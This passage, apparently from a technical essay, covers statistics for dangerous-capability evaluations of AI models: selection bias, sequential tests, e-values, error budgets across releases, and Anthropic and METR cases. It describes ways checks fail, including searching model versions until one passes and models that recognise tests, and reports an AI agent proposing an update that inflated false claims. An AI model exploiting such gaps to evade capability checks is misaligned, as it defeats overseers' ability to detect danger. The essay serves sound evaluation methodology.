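People who want to misuse a model can also try different prompts and tools and keep whatever works. In the last example, they would end up with the setting that scores 55%. The average over all ten settings is 46%, which would not show that the model can cross the threshold. Evaluators should therefore test the model in its best setting, if a real attacker could find and use it.

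How evaluators should handle the highest score depends on the test. In a clearing test, they have to rule out a crossing in every setting. This is an intersection-union test, so they can compare the highest score with the ordinary 5% cut-off, although the test loses some power. A model whose true score is 2.5 standard errors below the threshold in all ten settings would pass 80% of the time if the scores were perfectly correlated, but only 11% of the time if they were independent.

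In an alarm test, one high score is enough to declare a crossing, so the evaluators need a correction. With ten settings, the Bonferroni correction lowers the error rate for each to 0.5%, and a score has to be at least 2.58 standard errors above the threshold.

Evaluators can instead pick the best setting on one set of tasks and then run only that setting on fresh ones. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so the second score has no selection bias and an ordinary 5% alarm test works. A clearing test on the fresh tasks is weaker evidence, because it rules out a crossing only in the chosen setting, and the evaluators may have chosen a setting other than the best one.

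Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the bias on public leaderboards that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. They split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. A statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

Their correction uses only the existing tasks. They draw thousands of smaller samples from these tasks, find the winner in each, and measure how far that winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. The average excess, scaled to the full number of tasks, is the estimated bias. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks, the top score among 173 models was 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points. That is only about half a standard error, probably because few of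 the 173 models were close enough to the top to win by luck. But the estimated bias was larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

Evaluators could apply the same correction to their own settings if they keep the result for every task and setting, including the ones they don't publish.

### What Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes testing several snapshots, some with safety training and some without. Different snapshots did best in different areas. Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in its assessment as a precaution, and many of its dangerous capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

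It also ran 30 trials of each test of autonomy and usually reported the best one. Running more trials makes an average more precise, but it tends to raise the maximum. If the results are normally distributed, the best of 30 is about 2.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 is about 2.5. So a cut-off for a best result only makes sense for a stated number of attempts, ideally about as many as a real user would make.

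Some of the results depend heavily on this choice. On the medium version of a forecasting task, where a lower error is better, Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline in a single trial, with an error of 5.76 against 5.8. On 45 hard programming problems, Anthropic instead averaged ten trials, and the model solved 21.24 problems, below the cut-off of 22.5. The best trial could easily have been above it.

The choice of tools made a larger difference on a task about speeding up low-level machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 made the code up to 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and up to 427 times faster with an experimental one. The model's average result also exceeded the task's cut-off, a speed-up of 100 times, so the experimental scaffold did not change the outcome of that check. It did raise the model's best speed-up above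 300 times, which Anthropic estimates would take a human expert about 40 hours to reach.

Anthropic took this as a sign of "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", meaning the model may be capable of more than its usual tools allow. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It said the model was in a "gray zone" where this threshold was hard to rule out, but concluded that the model had not crossed it. The model had already passed most of the cut-offs on the automated tests, so Anthropic did not use those tests to rule out the threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

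The gap between 190 and 427 is probably too big to be luck, although Anthropic doesn't say how many trials it ran with the experimental scaffold. If the improvement is real, the higher figure is the relevant one for risk, since a determined user could build a better scaffold too. Testing on new, similar tasks would show whether the improvement carries over to other code.

### Searching for a version that passes

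Attackers choose among settings, but the developer chooses which version of the model to release. Trying many versions until one passes a clearing test is dangerous, because that version may have passed by luck.

Zhang and colleagues, who simulated release rules for model updates, also simulated this kind of search. They created up to 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the permitted limit, and tested each on 2,048 examples. When the developer could release any candidate that passed a clearing test with a 5% error rate, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials with 100 candidates. Dividing the error rate by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

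The 97.5% figure implies that each candidate passed about 3.6% of the time, so each test worked as intended and the failure came from searching across candidates. The candidates' scores were independent in the simulation. Real snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so the uncorrected figure would be lower for them.

Zhang and colleagues give two other ways to keep the 5% limit:

- The developer can search as much as it likes on development data, choose one candidate, and test that candidate once on separate data.
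- It can use the development data to put the candidates in order, test them in that order at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. Only candidates that passed before then are eligible for release.

The ordered method is a fixed sequence, applied to candidates instead of threshold levels. A poor candidate near the top ends the search early.

If a developer will release a version only when it passes the clearing tests for all thresholds, it only needs to correct for the number of versions it tries. With ten versions and eight thresholds, it can run every test at 0.5%, which is 5% divided by 10. It doesn't need to divide by 80, because the eight tests for each version already form an intersection-union test.

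A developer whose model fails a clearing test will want to change the model, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. The change may well make the model safer, but Zhang and colleagues treat a repaired model as a new attempt, which needs new data or a sequential test that the developer planned in advance.

### Test items wear out

New data matters because each decision based on a set of test items makes later scores on those items less reliable. Developers are more likely to keep a version that did well on the items by chance, and they build the next version on it. This happens even if no one trains on the items.

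In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The system scored them on a fixed set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 held-out items not used in the selection. With 16 selection items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the held-out ones. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

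If a team spends several months improving its prompts for a biology test on the same tasks, it will probably overestimate the model's ability and may raise a false alarm. Repeatedly adjusting a model until its score on that test falls below the threshold tends to make the team underestimate the ability, and it may miss that the model has crossed the threshold. Underestimation is harder to notice because the team was hoping the score would fall.

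The usual protection is a held-out set, which nobody uses while developing the model or the prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tuned prompts. The evaluator freezes the shortlist of prompts when tuning ends, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of items, using one part to choose among the prompts and the other to score the choice. In the paper's experiments on MMLU-Pro, this procedure sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

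A held-out set also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. An error of that size is small enough to detect an inflation of 20 points, but too large to tell whether a model close to a threshold is above or below it.

If a developer changes a model because of its score on held-out items, those items have helped to shape the next version and are no longer an independent test of it. A developer could use one set for everyday tuning and open a sealed set only for the final determination, then replace at least part of the sealed set before using it again.

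### Looking early and running more tests

Evaluators may also check the results as they arrive and stop once the test reaches significance. Each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck, even though the final report contains only one test.

Armitage and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in 1969. These are the classical figures for a two-sided 5% test with equally spaced looks at accumulating data:

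| Number of looks | Chance of a significant result when there is no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

The figures for a one-sided 5% test are slightly lower. Because each look includes all the earlier data, the increase is slower than for independent tests, but it never stops. An evaluator who could keep collecting data indefinitely would eventually get a significant result.

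Comparing several models makes the problem worse. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports simulations in which six equally accurate models took the same test and the evaluator checked their ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

Rerunning an unclear test has the same effect. Suppose a clearing test with 400 tasks falls short, so the evaluators add another 400 and pool all 800 results. A model exactly on the threshold now has an 8% chance of passing at one of the two looks. If they instead run a separate test on 400 new tasks and accept a pass on either test, the chance is nearly 10%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn about this in robotics, where each trial takes a lot of human effort and researchers often run only 10 to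 60. Adding trials to an inconclusive fixed-size test and then repeating the test is a form of p-hacking, even when unintentional.

Selective follow-up can also introduce bias, even when there is no formal test. In the Opus 4.6 survey, 11 of the 16 staff initially thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three thought it likely with better tools, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view. All five had either meant something else or became more pessimistic, so the final count of yes answers was zero out of 16. The clarifications may all be correct, but the card mentions no similar follow-up with the other 11. If Anthropic questioned only the people who had answered yes, the count could only go down.

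Sometimes a rerun is necessary, for example when a tool crashes or the grading software rejects correct answers. Evaluators can avoid most of the bias by deciding beforehand what counts as a fault and rerunning every affected trial, whatever its score.

### Planning the looks in advance

Evaluators who want to look early can use a group-sequential design. They fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter limit at each one than they would for a single look, so that the chance of making at least one error across all the looks stays at 5%. In Pocock's (1977) version, the limit is the same at every look.

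For a one-sided test with two equally spaced looks, the limit is about 1.875 standard errors, instead of 1.645 for a single test. With the 400-task suite, the evaluators could clear a model after 200 tasks if it scored below 43.4%, and otherwise after 400 if it scored below 45.3%. A single test at the end would require a score below 45.9%.

This reduces power only slightly and saves many tasks. A model with a true score of 43.75%, which is 2.5 standard errors below the threshold with 400 tasks, would pass about 76% of the time instead of 80%. It would take about 310 tasks on average instead of 400. Other designs set a very strict limit at the first look, which leaves the final limit close to the ordinary one.

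Group-sequential limits only cover the looks that the evaluators planned. They do not help a team that decides afterwards to add another 200 tasks.

### Testing by betting

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential clearing test is a sequential probability ratio test that lets evaluators check the results after every trial. The ratio is the probability of the results so far at one level of ability divided by their probability at another. Evaluators stop when it reaches an upper or lower limit.

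E-values generalise this idea. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the presumption is true. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the presumption. If the presumption is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator can therefore reject the presumption as soon as the e-value reaches 20 and keep the error rate to at most 5%, no matter when or why the testing stops. For an error rate of α, the threshold is 1/α. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid.

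Take the clearing test again. The presumption is that the model solves at least 50% of tasks, and the evaluators bet that it solves 40%:

1. They start with an e-value of 1.
2. When the model fails a task, they multiply by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it solves one, they multiply by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.
3. They clear the model if the e-value reaches 20.

If the model's true score is exactly 50%, the average multiplier is (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, so the bet is fair. Suppose the model solves 38 of the first 100 tasks. The e-value is then 1.2^62 × 0.8^38, or about 16.9, which is too low to stop. If the model fails the next task, the e-value rises to 20.2 and the evaluators can stop. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), this kind of running ratio is equivalent to the sequential probability ratio test without a lower limit.

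Because evaluators can stop at any time, the e-value method requires much stronger evidence than a fixed 5% test. An ordinary test of 101 tasks would have given a p-value below 1% for the same results. A model with a true score of 40% would pass after about 150 tasks on average. But if the evaluators can run at most 400 tasks, a model at 43.75% would pass about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a fixed test and 76% for the design with two looks. A poorly chosen bet lowers the power further but never raises the error rate.

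E-values are particularly useful when results are unclear. As *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains, evaluators can multiply e-values from different times without losing validity. If one batch of tasks gives 8 and a fresh batch gives 3, the combined value is 24, and the evaluators can clear the model. They have to include every batch, even those that lower the total.

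An average of e-values is also a valid e-value, even when the results depend on each other. An evaluator running alarm tests in ten settings can split the initial $1 equally among them and declare a crossing when the average reaches 20. If one setting reaches 150, another reaches 60 and the rest are near zero, the average is about 21. A Bonferroni correction would have required at least one setting to reach 200.

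Two evaluators testing the same model may stop at different points. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that this can make results harder to reproduce unless the evaluators tightly control randomness, for instance by fixing the task order.

### Audits that follow the evidence

When one kind of prompt gets a worrying answer, skilled testers try more prompts like it rather than working through a fixed list of tasks. This breaks the assumptions of an ordinary statistical test, because earlier results influence which cases they try next.

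*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to make this kind of search statistically valid. The method tests the hypothesis that the system performs acceptably on every sufficiently large group of cases. The auditor repeatedly chooses a group that looks weak, draws a case from it and bets that the system will do badly. The 5% limit holds however the auditor picks the groups, as long as each choice uses only earlier results.

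One experiment tested this on a language-model system that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the minimum acceptable level was 83%. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In another experiment, with simulated weaknesses, an auditor that already knew where the problem was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

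The same method would suit a search for dangerous abilities. Suppose the presumption is that the model succeeds on no more than 5% of attempts with any broad type of prompt, and the testers bet on 25%. Each success multiplies the e-value by 5, and each failure multiplies it by about 0.79. Three successes in ten attempts give an e-value of about 24, which is enough to declare a crossing, even if the testers changed their approach after every attempt.

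Clearing a model this way is much harder. Zhou and colleagues test a second presumption, that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a weakness within a set budget of cases. They prove that no valid test has more than a trivial chance of rejecting this presumption before the budget runs out. Rejecting it also shows only that the system passed this particular audit. In their experiments, auditors with less effective fixed strategies often passed systems that had real weaknesses. A pass is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor would find a weakness whenever one exists, and the e-value can't establish that.

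## Controlling errors over a series of releases

The corrections so far limit the errors within a single release. Two months later, the developer in the running example releases another model, runs the same eight checks and can make the same errors again.

### Why releases differ from repeated looks

Drug trial researchers also test repeatedly, and a group-sequential design keeps their overall error rate at 5%. This works because every test concerns the same drug. The second test includes the data from the first, the researchers know how many tests there will be, and the drug's true effect stays the same throughout.

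Each new AI model has its own true ability, so evaluators can't pool a March model's results with an October model's. Ability usually rises from one release to the next, and one developer's successive models may stay below a threshold for two years and then cross it. Nobody knows how many releases there will be.

Developers seldom replace a model with a less capable one, so if a model crosses a threshold in March, its successor in October very likely will too. A correct finding that the March model was below the threshold is little evidence about the October model.

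### How the two errors build up

With eight independent alarm tests at a 5% error rate, a model exactly on all eight thresholds has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm at each release. An event with probability p at each release first happens after 1/p releases on average, so the first false alarm comes after about three releases, or half a year. If the models are exactly on only four of the thresholds, it comes after a little over five releases.

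With clearing tests, the chance of missing a crossing at least once grows with each release. If a model line sits exactly at one threshold and each test wrongly clears it 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong clearance in six releases is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%. Over three years, at six releases a year, it is 60%.

A line that keeps improving is less of a problem, because its releases are soon so far past the threshold that a clearing test hardly ever passes them. The next table follows a line for six releases, the first of which is exactly at the threshold. It assumes that errors are independent and, for alarm tests, that the developer keeps the safeguards on after the first alarm.

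| Rise per release, in standard errors | Clearing tests: chance of at least one wrong clearance | Alarm tests: average number of the six models released without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 10.5% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 1.9 |

A model line that gains five percentage points (two standard errors) per release on the 400-task suite would do better than the last row of the table. The accumulation of errors matters most when progress stalls near a threshold, for instance because the developer has started filtering dangerous material out of its training data.

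### When repeating a test helps

Repeating an alarm test at each release makes it more likely to detect a lasting crossing. A test with a 20% chance of missing a model that has clearly crossed a threshold has a 4% chance of missing two such models in a row, if the errors are independent. But detection may come too late for the first model, which still has a 20% chance of being released without safeguards.

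If the developer uses the same tasks at both releases, the errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of missing both models is about 8.5%. With perfect correlation it is 20%, the same as with a single test.

Shared elicitation failures are harder to fix. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the team's prompts and tools are too weak to bring out the ability at all. The chance of a miss is then 28% after one release and about 14% after two, and it never falls below 10%. New tasks don't help, but a second team that develops its own prompts might.

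Faults of this kind can last a long time. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The fault was in a safeguard, not a capability test, but eleven months would cover five or six releases in the running example.

### An error budget with no last release

A developer can limit the total chance of a wrong clearance without knowing how many models it will release. One schedule for this comes from Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. Applied to one capability threshold, it works like this:

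1. Choose δ, the highest acceptable chance of ever wrongly clearing a model. Here it is 5%.
2. Number the models in the order in which they are tested: r = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. Run the clearing test on model r with an error rate of 6δ/(π²r²).
4. Count every attempt, including those that fail.

The shares add up to δ because their sum is 6δ/π² times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which equals π²/6. Leonhard Euler found this value in the 1730s by writing sin(x)/x both as a series, which begins 1 − x²/6, and as the product (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…, which has one factor for each pair of points where the function is zero. Multiplying out the product gives an x² coefficient of −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). This must equal the series coefficient, −1/6, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6.

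The chance of at least one wrong clearance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it can't exceed 5% no matter how many releases there are. Other schedules also work, such as shares of δ/(r(r + 1)). Their total is easier to check, because each share equals δ/r − δ/(r + 1), so everything after the first term cancels and the sum is δ.

Later models need much stronger evidence. The table uses a model whose true score is 2.5 standard errors below the threshold when the suite has 400 tasks.

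| Model | Share of the 5% | Standard errors below the threshold needed to pass | Chance of clearing this model with 400 tasks | Tasks needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 1.88 | 73% | about 470 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 2.43 | 53% | about 680 |
| 3rd | 0.34% | 2.71 | 42% | about 810 |
| 6th | 0.08% | 3.14 | 26% | about 1,010 |
| 60th | 0.0008% | 4.30 | 4% | about 1,690 |

The share shrinks with the square of the model's number, so it falls a hundredfold between the 6th model and the 60th. The number of tasks grows far more slowly, increasing by about two-thirds over the same span.

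The developer could instead renew the 5% every year and divide it equally among six releases. Each test would then have an error rate of 0.83% and need about 670 tasks, no matter how many years had passed. This gives a weaker guarantee, because a line that stayed exactly at the threshold for ten years would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong clearance.

A yearly budget is probably the better choice for most developers. Thresholds and tests seldom stay the same for ten years, and a board or regulator that reviews the programme annually can use an annual figure. A developer that has several thresholds with separate safeguards and wants one limit for all of them also has to divide each share among the areas.

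### Moving to the next share only after a failure

The schedule is stricter than necessary. The developer can keep using the same share as long as its clearing tests succeed, and move to the next share only when a test fails.

To see why, take all the models tested at the first share. If some of them have crossed the threshold, one can be wrongly cleared only if the first crossed model passes, because a failure would have ended the run. That happens at most 3.0% of the time, however many releases the run lasts. The same argument applies to every later run, so the total chance of a wrong clearance is still at most 5%. The model in the table would then have a 73% chance of clearance at every release until its first failure, rather than a chance that drops to 26% by the sixth release.

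Fallback procedures in drug trials use the same idea. When a test succeeds, it passes its error rate on to the next one. Tian and Ramdas (2021) note that such procedures extend easily to a series of tests with no fixed end.

A stricter developer could leave the safeguards on permanently after the first failure. With only one run, every test could use the full 5%. But a model line that stayed 2.5 standard errors below the threshold would have only about a 27% chance of avoiding needless safeguards across six releases.

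All these rules require each test to keep its error rate regardless of what happened at earlier releases, so no schedule can compensate for test items that are no longer reliable after repeated use.

### Continual validation

Sun and colleagues published their method in October 2026 for AI agents that analyse data. One of their agents decides whether a generic drug delivers its active substance like the original. Developers keep updating such agents, and an update that finds more true effects may also report more false ones. Sun and colleagues want the agent to keep improving while its rate of false claims never exceeds 5%.

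Each update goes through these steps:

1. The validator freezes the new version.
2. It then simulates new datasets in which there is nothing to find, under many different conditions (called scenarios).
3. It calculates an upper confidence bound on how often the version makes a false claim in each scenario. The confidence level comes from the error budget.
4. It deploys the version only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Otherwise the previous version stays in use.

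The lifetime budget of 0.5% caps the chance of ever deploying a version whose false claim rate exceeds 4.52% in any tested scenario, no matter who proposes the updates or how many there are. If the data for a later decision resemble one of the scenarios, that decision has at most a 5% chance of being a false claim (4.52%, plus 0.5% of the remaining 95.48%). The scenarios need no multiple-comparisons correction of their own because a version must pass in all of them, which makes this an intersection-union test.

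The budget is needed because, at a fixed confidence level, the chance of having approved a bad version grows with each update. If every proposed version is slightly too error-prone and each check uses 95% confidence, the chance of approving at least one exceeds 50% after 14 updates. At 99.5% confidence, this takes 139 updates.

In the experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. Sun and colleagues ran every deployment rule 20 times on the drug agent and 20 times on an agent that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app.

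| Rule for deploying an update | Drug agent: runs with a version above 5% | Shopping agent: runs with a version above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy everything | 100% | 60% |
| Deploy if it detects more true effects | 100% | 95% |
| Check on the same stored test set each time | 20% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Without validation, false claim rates reached 0.098 for the drug agent and 0.183 for the shopping agent. With continual validation, they were at most 0.045 and 0.044. The method retained 82% and 96% of the power that the best valid updates could have given. Choosing only from a list of versions fixed in advance was also safe but retained 52% and 80% of that power.

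In one run, Claude proposed checking the shopping data every day, which raised the false claim rate to 0.17. The validator rejected the update. Claude then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only for very small p-values and adjusted the final cut-off, much like a group-sequential design.

These error rates are for data analysis and don't estimate how often developers clear dangerous models, but the structure carries over. Sun and colleagues say that the method needs only a valid upper confidence bound on the risk, and a bound on a model's success rate at dangerous tasks would qualify. The rules about freezing the version first, using new data and counting failed attempts apply unchanged.

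The sample sizes are harder to carry over to capability testing, because simulated datasets are easy to generate, while each capability task may take an expert hours to write. One version whose true rate was half a percentage point below the limit needed about 28,000 simulated datasets per scenario for a 90% chance of passing. An update that made no claims beyond those of a trusted standard analysis needed only 1,414, rising to 4,050 at the thousandth update, but capability testers have no such analysis to compare with.

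The proof also assumes that a version cannot tell simulated studies from real ones. Some language models recognise tests, so this assumption may be false for capability checks.

### Budgets that refill

An error budget limits the chance of ever making a wrong rejection. Online false discovery control limits the share of wrong rejections instead, as Benjamini-Hochberg does for a single batch. ("Online" means that the tests arrive one at a time.) Foster and Stine introduced the first such method, alpha-investing, in 2008. In one version, the tester manages an account of error probability:

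1. The account starts with 4.75%.
2. Before each test, the tester chooses an error rate a. The account must hold at least a/(1 − a).
3. If the test rejects its presumption, the account gains 5%.
4. If it doesn't, the account loses a/(1 − a).

Roughly speaking, this keeps the expected number of wrong rejections below 5% of the expected number of all rejections.

If the tester risks half the account each time and rejects nothing, the allowed error rate falls from 2.3% at the first test to 0.07% at the sixth and 0.005% at the tenth. This decline, which statisticians call alpha-death, is a serious problem for alarm tests because a long series of harmless models leaves the account nearly empty when the first dangerous one arrives. At the tenth test, the developer would miss a model that had clearly crossed the threshold 92% of the time.

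Tests meant to clear a model have the opposite problem. Every clearance adds to the account, so the padding problem from a single release can also build up over several. After ten easy clearances, the account holds about 55%. The tester can then use 30 points on one doubtful threshold, which allows a 23% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at that threshold.

Later methods reduce both problems. LORD sets each test's error rate based on how long ago earlier rejections occurred. ADDIS doesn't count tests with very large p-values against the error allowance, which helps alarm tests because models far below a threshold produce p-values close to 1. Ramdas and colleagues proposed in 2017 that old rejections should gradually count for less, so that a tester can't rely on them indefinitely. But all of these methods control the share of rejections that are errors, which is a poor fit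 for clearances.

### Looking for a change

The methods above test each model separately. Change detection combines evidence from successive models to identify when capability crossed the threshold.

The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For one threshold, it works like this:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. At each release, take the score's distance above the threshold in standard errors, subtract 0.5 and add the result to the total.
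3. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 4.

Suppose five models in a row score 1.2, 1.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors above the threshold. None would trigger an alarm in a test of a single release, which requires a score of 1.645. The running total, which adds each score minus 0.5, is 0.7, 1.7, 2.1, 3.0 and then 4.1, so the developer raises an alarm at the fifth release. Resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative keeps years of low scores from cancelling out the first high ones.

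A CUSUM has no overall error rate, because with enough releases it will always give a false alarm eventually. Its designers instead choose the average time to a false alarm and then try to keep the detection delay short. These are standard figures for independent results:

| Rule | Average releases to a false alarm, line at the threshold | Average releases to detection, line at +1 | Line at +2 | Line at +2.5 |
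|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm test at 5% | 20 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Single alarm test, cut-off at 2.75 | 336 | 25 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| CUSUM as above | 336 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the same false alarm rate, the CUSUM detects a small crossing three times as fast as a single test. But it still takes 8.4 releases, or about 17 months in the running example, which is too long to leave a dangerous model without safeguards. A CUSUM would be more useful for automated tests on weekly snapshots, where the same delay would be about two months.

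It is also very sensitive to shared errors. If a fixed task set is half a standard error easier than intended, the average time to a false alarm drops from 336 releases to about 27.

Developers can also compare a new model with an old one to decide whether it needs a full round of checks, as Google DeepMind does. They should compare it with the last version that had a full round. If a developer always compares with the previous version and retests only after a gain of more than four points, six successive gains of three points add up to 18 points without a retest. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied a similar problem in medical software, a gradual decline they call bio-creep.

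Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test for comparing two models. It scores the outputs of both and uses e-values to check whether the scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. In one experiment, they removed the safety training from three small models in stages and measured how toxic the outputs became. With a 5% error rate, the test detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes. They suggest running a full evaluation when the test detects a change. They tested it on toxicity and translation, so its power to detect changes in dangerous abilities is unknown.

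### Watching many thresholds at once

With eight thresholds, a developer has eight streams of evidence. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares three ways to test, at the 5% level, the presumption that all the streams are fine. Each stream has an e-value that grows as evidence of a problem comes in. Bonferroni and the average rule work as they do for several settings. With eight streams, Bonferroni rejects the presumption when one e-value reaches 160, and the average rule rejects it when the mean of all eight reaches 20. The product rule multiplies the eight e-values and rejects the presumption when the result reaches 20, but it requires the streams to be independent.

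Whether it is better to multiply or average the e-values depends on how many streams have a problem. If all eight e-values are 1.5, the product is about 26 and the presumption fails, although the average is only 1.5. If one e-value is 170 and the other seven are 0.5, the average is about 22, but the product is only 1.3.

Bharti and colleagues prove limits on how long each rule takes on average. The limit for Bonferroni depends only on the strongest stream and grows with the logarithm of the number of streams. They also construct a balanced test that matches Bonferroni when few streams have a problem and is much faster when many do.

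For capability thresholds, this is a test of whether the model has crossed at least one of the eight. It can give a developer early warning when a new model has improved a little in every area. It doesn't show which threshold the model has crossed, so the developer still needs separate tests to decide which safeguards to switch on.

### Delays in noticing a crossing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) is an early attempt to calculate how late testers notice a threshold crossing. It places danger on a single scale and estimates a model's danger as the highest level that any test has shown the model to reach, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

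If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity k, the chance that testers have noticed a crossing is 1 − e^(−kd), where d is how far the model is past the threshold. With k = 1, the chance rises from zero at the threshold to 63% one unit past it and 95% three units past it. On average, a model line gets 1/k past the threshold before testers notice, so doubling the sensitivity halves that distance.

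The delay in this model comes from gaps between tests, because Bova and colleagues assume that an AI system always fails tests beyond its true level. This assumption also means there are no false alarms to correct for. They recommend dividing resources between tests close to current abilities and tests for much more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump doesn't go unnoticed for long. They also expect competition between developers to make delays worse.

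Anthropic may since have had a delay of this kind with its threshold for automated AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covers Anthropic's August report. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The review appeared on November 5, almost four months later. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

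This threshold is hard to check at a single release because one of its conditions concerns the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Even with a year of models to measure, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appears to have been crossed already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company would soon report where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

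METR's data included several unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. A model that speeds up research inside the company can matter for the automated research threshold even if it is never released. The error budget for that threshold should therefore count internal models as well as public ones.

### When the threshold or the test changes

Error budgets depend on the developer being able to keep numbering its checks against the same threshold, but developers revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which defines the company's thresholds, reached version 3.0 in February, after at least four earlier versions since 2023, and version 3.2 in April. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

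In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He worries more about the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He thinks such substitution is a reasonable main scenario, but that other routes to a novel weapon also matter.

If a developer redefines a threshold just before its sixth release and treats the new definition as a fresh start, the error rate for the next clearing test rises from 0.08% to 3.0%, 36 times as high. Every restart also adds another 5% to the total. A developer that redefined its thresholds and restarted every year would in effect have a yearly error budget, even if it told the public otherwise.

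The developer can avoid this by continuing the count. The threshold can change between models, because the proof requires only that the developer fix the threshold and the error rate before testing each model. The total chance of wrongly clearing a model, under the definition in force when it was tested, is still at most 5%.

That guarantee does not cover whether the new definition is a good one. If a developer narrows a threshold, a model that was above it can end up below it without any statistical error, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Sun and colleagues prevent the equivalent problem by letting the validator add scenarios but never remove one. A developer that narrows a threshold could similarly test the next model against both definitions and publish both results. If it broadens a threshold, its earlier clearances no longer apply, and it has to retest the models still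 in use.

Replacing a test is simpler when the threshold stays the same. The count continues, and new tasks make errors less correlated between releases. But if scores change, readers can't tell whether the model or the test caused the change unless the developer runs both tests on at least one model.

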